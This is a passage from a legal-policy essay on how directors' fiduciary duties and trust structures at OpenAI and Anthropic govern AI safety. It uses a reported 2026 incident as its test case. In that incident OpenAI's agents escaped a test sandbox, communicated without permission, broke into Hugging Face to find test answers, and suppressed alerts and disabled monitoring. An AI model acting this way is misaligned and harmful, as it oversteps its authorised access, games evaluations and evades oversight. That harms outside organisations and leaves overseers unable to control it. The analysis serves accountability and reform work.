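The trustees are fiduciaries too. Because the trust is a Delaware purpose trust, they owe their duty to its purpose and not to any person. Anthropic created the trust to help it balance its goals responsibly, so the trustees' duty is closer to the directors' duty to balance than to a duty to put safety first. A trustee would breach this duty by choosing directors solely to raise the share price, and might also breach it by choosing directors determined to close the company whatever the cost to stockholders.

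Someone must be able to enforce a purpose trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes lawyers who described Anthropic's trust in 2023. They wrote that its agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the equity for long enough. Investors could use that right against trustees who did too much, but they would have little reason to use it against trustees who did too little, because a passive trust would rarely cost them money.

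The other trustees are best placed to object to a passive trustee, because they can decline to renew a colleague's one-year term. This power protects the mission if most trustees take it seriously, but a passive majority could also use it to drop a colleague who does.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but Fried and Reiter think this has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. At the restructuring, stockholders other than the Foundation owned 74% of the company, including Microsoft's 27%. If votes were proportional to those holdings, nobody could have removed a director this way without Microsoft's support.

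The attorneys general expect the OpenAI Foundation to use its appointment power for the mission, and they can apparently intervene if it keeps directors who act against the mission. The Foundation therefore answers to elected officials, whereas only insiders can overrule Anthropic's trust.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be judging themselves when the Foundation decides whether to replace PBC directors. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, are directors of the Foundation alone. Christiano attends the PBC's board as an observer without a vote. To have the Foundation replace a PBC director who had ignored a safety problem, the two would need four more votes for a majority of the full board, all from people who sit on the PBC's board with that director.

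Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI's explanation that shared directors help the mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance". This explanation has some merit, because directors who attend both boards know what the company is planning, and Ben & Jerry's shows how badly things can go when a mission board and an owner work against each other.

Critics object to the same people sitting on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders cannot easily tell how well the company is governed because it has to publish so little.

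The critics have the better case on appointments. The Foundation could get the information it needs by sending more observers like Christiano, and more of its directors could then vote on removing a PBC director they had not worked with. Separating the boards completely would make the Foundation's directors easier to mislead, because they would only hear about the company secondhand, so the Foundation would also need its own expert staff.

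Power over appointments works slowly. At OpenAI, Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal safety group. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release directly. Anthropic's trust has to work through the board, and Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board decides on releases. If the trust disagreed with a launch, it might have to replace directors, who might then have to replace the chief executive, and by then the model could have been in use for months.

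## One safety failure judged under each theory

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took about two and a half days to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, whereas replacing directors takes months. The attack is a good test of the theories because it harmed another company, and because OpenAI already had two boards, a safety committee and a mission-only rule.

### The attack and the warnings before it

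To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. About 700 of them took part. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its services (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

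Not For Private Gain compiles the earlier warnings, using OpenAI's disclosures. The agents had been exchanging messages without permission since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests.

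The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replies that most of the cases it has found were low-severity and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

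The public record does not show what the directors knew. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

### Five duties, one set of facts

The table assumes that California's allegations are true and that each duty in turn applied to OpenAI's directors.

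| Theory | Duty breached | Plaintiff | Standard of review | Likely remedy | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Monitor serious risks to the company and respond to warnings | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Bad faith | Money for the company, or new safety procedures in a settlement | No public evidence that directors knew, and OpenAI lost little |
| Team production | Keep the bargain with contributors, such as safety researchers | Only a shareholder | Business judgment rule, or bad faith for oversight | The same; contributors can also leave | Hugging Face is not on the team |
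| Stakeholder balancing in a PBC | Weigh the harm to outsiders | Stockholders with 2%, about $25 billion | Whether any person of sound judgment would approve | A court order, rarely damages | Almost nobody can sue |
| Safety clause | Consider only the mission on safety issues | A stockholder, including the Foundation | Which interests the directors considered | A court order | The board may have decided nothing |
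| Charitable purpose | Use the Foundation's powers to protect the mission | An attorney general | Deference to informed, good-faith decisions | Orders on staffing and oversight, or removal of directors | The attorney general has to choose to sue |

A shareholder would have the easiest route into court but would find it hard to win. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. An oversight claim would depend on which of these the directors did, because directors who miss a warning have not acted in bad faith. The June 27 advice looks damning now, but it came from responders, and the shareholder would have to show that it reached the board. Even then, the directors could point to the July 4 to 7 repair as proof that managers were dealing with the problem, as Boeing's directors successfully did in their second case. A claim against the executive in charge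 of the tests might be stronger, since that person is more likely to have seen the advice.

The shareholder would also struggle to show a large loss. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Under shareholder primacy, the attack matters only for the losses it causes OpenAI, which so far appear to be a short delay and legal fees.

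Under team production theory, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI because it promised careful monitoring could complain that the company broke its bargain with her. She could not enforce that bargain as an employee, but she could resign. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, though nothing public connects the two events. Hugging Face has no complaint under this theory, because it had invested nothing in OpenAI that it could lose.

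Stakeholder theory puts the victims at the center. They are easy to identify here, so critics' objection that nobody can say who the stakeholders are has little force in this case. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists targets besides Hugging Face that California named, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. None of these organizations could sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance their interests, although Hugging Face could sue the company for the damage it suffered.

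The safety clause seems to fit this case, since testing an unreleased model's hacking ability is plainly a safety and security issue. But the clause binds the board, and employees appear to have made the decisions. If the directors did approve the restart on July 7, they could argue that humanity benefits from knowing how dangerous a model is before its release. A stockholder could defeat that reasonable argument only with evidence that the directors wanted to protect a launch date. California's position is also awkward because its Attorney General's memorandum, read literally, records that OpenAI's certificate contains the clause, so a director who ignored the clause would not necessarily have violated the memorandum.

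The charitable purpose theory fits this failure best. An attorney general does not have to show that OpenAI lost money. The Foundation's committee had the power to require safeguards, and its directors had a duty to use that power for the mission. The restructuring agreements also require the for-profit company to give the Foundation the resources and staff it reasonably needs, but the Foundation seems to have no oversight staff. A judge could order OpenAI to provide that staff without first deciding what benefits humanity. Courts would still defer to the directors' honest, informed decisions, so the attorney general would do better to challenge the lack of staff than any particular choice about a test.

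### What California and the nonprofits did

Bonta instead sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The complaint's caption cites only these laws and names no director or officer. Its opening account accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" and misleading the public, but does not mention fiduciary duties or the 2025 memorandum.

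Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had presented the memorandum as protection against this kind of failure. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Outsiders have asked him to check whether OpenAI is keeping to the agreement. Economic Security Project published one such request from a coalition that also wanted a new valuation of the nonprofit's assets. These outsiders cannot enforce the memorandum themselves because that power belongs to Bonta.

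He had clear reasons to prefer unfair competition and nuisance. He does not have to prove what any director knew, and the business judgment rule does not protect a company that deceives the public. He can also ask for orders that change how OpenAI tests its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices.

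The civil penalties are harder to predict. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the more than 17,000 actions in the attack would raise it to about $85 million, which is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's value. But the state also alleges deception, and if the judge instead counted each of ten million misled customers, the maximum would be $50 billion.

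The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, which helps Bonta. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing. A judge in San Francisco will have to decide whether a risk to everyone with an internet connection resembles the risk from lead paint.

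Suing the Foundation could also reduce the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect, because the Foundation would pay any penalty out of them. A victory might force OpenAI to monitor its tests but leave the Foundation's directors no better at supervising the company. But it would help shareholders who later wanted to sue the directors, because the penalty would be a loss to the company and the evidence might show who had received the warnings.

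Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a much broader case in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits, which include Public Citizen, want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI direct research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They rely partly on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

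In this suit, all five developers face the same claim under the same law, whether they are PBCs like Anthropic or ordinary corporations like Meta. But the nonprofits are asking a judge to halt an industry that California's legislature has chosen to regulate, and I expect most judges would refuse. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it let a medical association sue because it had diverted staff time to fighting the practice it objected to.

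### How a specific law sharpens a vague duty

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, a state law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", which would have been OpenAI's most obvious defense. The nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

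Laws that regulate developers can also change their directors' duties. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run monitors during every test of hacking ability, and a manager tells the directors that the monitors are off. Under SB 53, directors who do nothing are knowingly letting the company break the law, which is disloyal. An exculpation clause would not protect them, and a shareholder with a single share could sue. Without the statute, the company would be breaking only its own policy, and a judge could treat the lapse as a business risk.

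SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but directors may not knowingly break the law, even if the fine is trivial. The law also makes it easier to prove what directors knew, because it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The Hugging Face attack exposed two gaps in the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. The older document also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, whereas under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain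 input". A law that makes published promises binding gives companies a reason to promise less, so it needs to set a minimum for those promises.

The other gap is in reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but KQED found that the law did not require a report on this attack. Most categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception does not apply. The prosecutor would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

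Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog's accusation that OpenAI had breached SB 53 with a model release in February. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so the watchdog could do little more than publish its complaint.

New York's RAISE Act follows much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Not For Private Gain still treated SB 53 as binding on OpenAI in September 2026. If Congress replaced the state laws with equally specific federal ones, directors would have to obey those instead. Shareholders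 would again have to argue about business risk if Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them.

The federal government has so far relied on promises from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Under the accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

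Breaking a voluntary commitment is not illegal, so directors who let the deadline pass would not be disloyal for that reason alone. But once they had read an auditor's report that monitors were off during dangerous tests, they could no longer say that nobody told them. And a company that advertised its audits while ignoring the results would risk the kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

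### Ways to write safety into the duty

Reformers have several ideas for making directors' duties more specific without waiting for a legislature. The July attack shows what each might have changed.

A developer could put specific obligations in its certificate of incorporation, such as a rule that no test may resume after a model escapes until an independent committee approves in writing. OpenAI would then have needed the committee's approval to restart on July 7. Nobody would have had to weigh humanity's interests to tell whether OpenAI had complied, and the warning would have reached people with the power to act on it.

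Detailed technical rules belong outside the certificate because they go out of date. A rule requiring monitors to read a model's written reasoning would be useless for a model that didn't write its reasoning down. Policies also go out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a review at least once a year, yet the company had not updated it for 17 months. The certificate could therefore name who must approve a restart and require the committee to renew the technical policy every year.

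Deadlines seem to work. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. After ten months it still hadn't found one, but Christiano joined just before the deadline. No such deadline applied to the Foundation's oversight staff.

Another proposal is to hold senior officers personally accountable. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued over ChatGPT's alleged harms, seeking to make Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". British banking regulators hold managers accountable more systematically. Since 2016 they have required banks to name a senior manager for each important area, and they can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. Under a similar rule, one named person at OpenAI would have had to answer for the advice of June 27.

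Personal liability makes people careful, but it can also make them secretive. A boss who could lose her career over an escaped model may discourage her engineers from putting the escape in writing. The rule would therefore need to punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake and protect people who report problems early.

Independent auditors can partly address secrecy. In October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who tried to evade the monitors might find such weaknesses before the agents do. An auditor who works for the executives planning a launch has a reason to be lenient, so a board committee should choose the auditor, set the questions and receive the full report. At OpenAI, that should be a committee of the Foundation's board, provided it is given the staff to assess the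 report.

Wider rights to sue would have done the least to prevent this attack, because outsiders did not know about the warnings until it was over. Such rights would matter more as support for the other reforms. For instance, a testing organization with a contractual right to sue could enforce a promise to get independent approval before any restart. It would also need a right to prompt notice of an escape, because it could not sue over one it did not know about.

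An auditor with an explicit duty to check would probably have helped most. The failure in July was largely one of information and authority. People inside OpenAI saw signs of trouble, but there is no public evidence that anyone independent of the project learned of them in time. Personal accountability would strengthen this arrangement, but it would not give directors any new information.

### Whether boards can replace regulators

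Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, doubt that internal reforms can ever be enough. They had once hoped that OpenAI's structure would let it govern itself, but in May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to start building effective regulation. The 2025 restructuring gave the Foundation's committee firmer powers over safety than critics had expected, and the attack still happened within nine months. One failure doesn't prove that boards are useless, but it supports Toner and McCauley's view that a board with good intentions and legal authority needs outside pressure.

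The opposing view is that regulators know too little. OpenAI (2025) told California that national bodies can carry out safety tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. Directors have a further advantage over any government because they can question researchers directly and stop a project the same day without proving that it is illegal.

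The attack weakens this argument, because OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. Directors have a right to information that regulators lack, but that right helps only if they know what to ask for. The companies are also responsible for some of the regulators' ignorance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Attorneys general from 15 states have joined in demanding more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

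A lack of information therefore supports disclosure laws more than it supports leaving safety to boards. OpenAI's responders linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27. If a law had required developers to report signs of an escape during internal tests to both a regulator and the board within 72 hours, the report would have been due on June 30, a week before the tests resumed.
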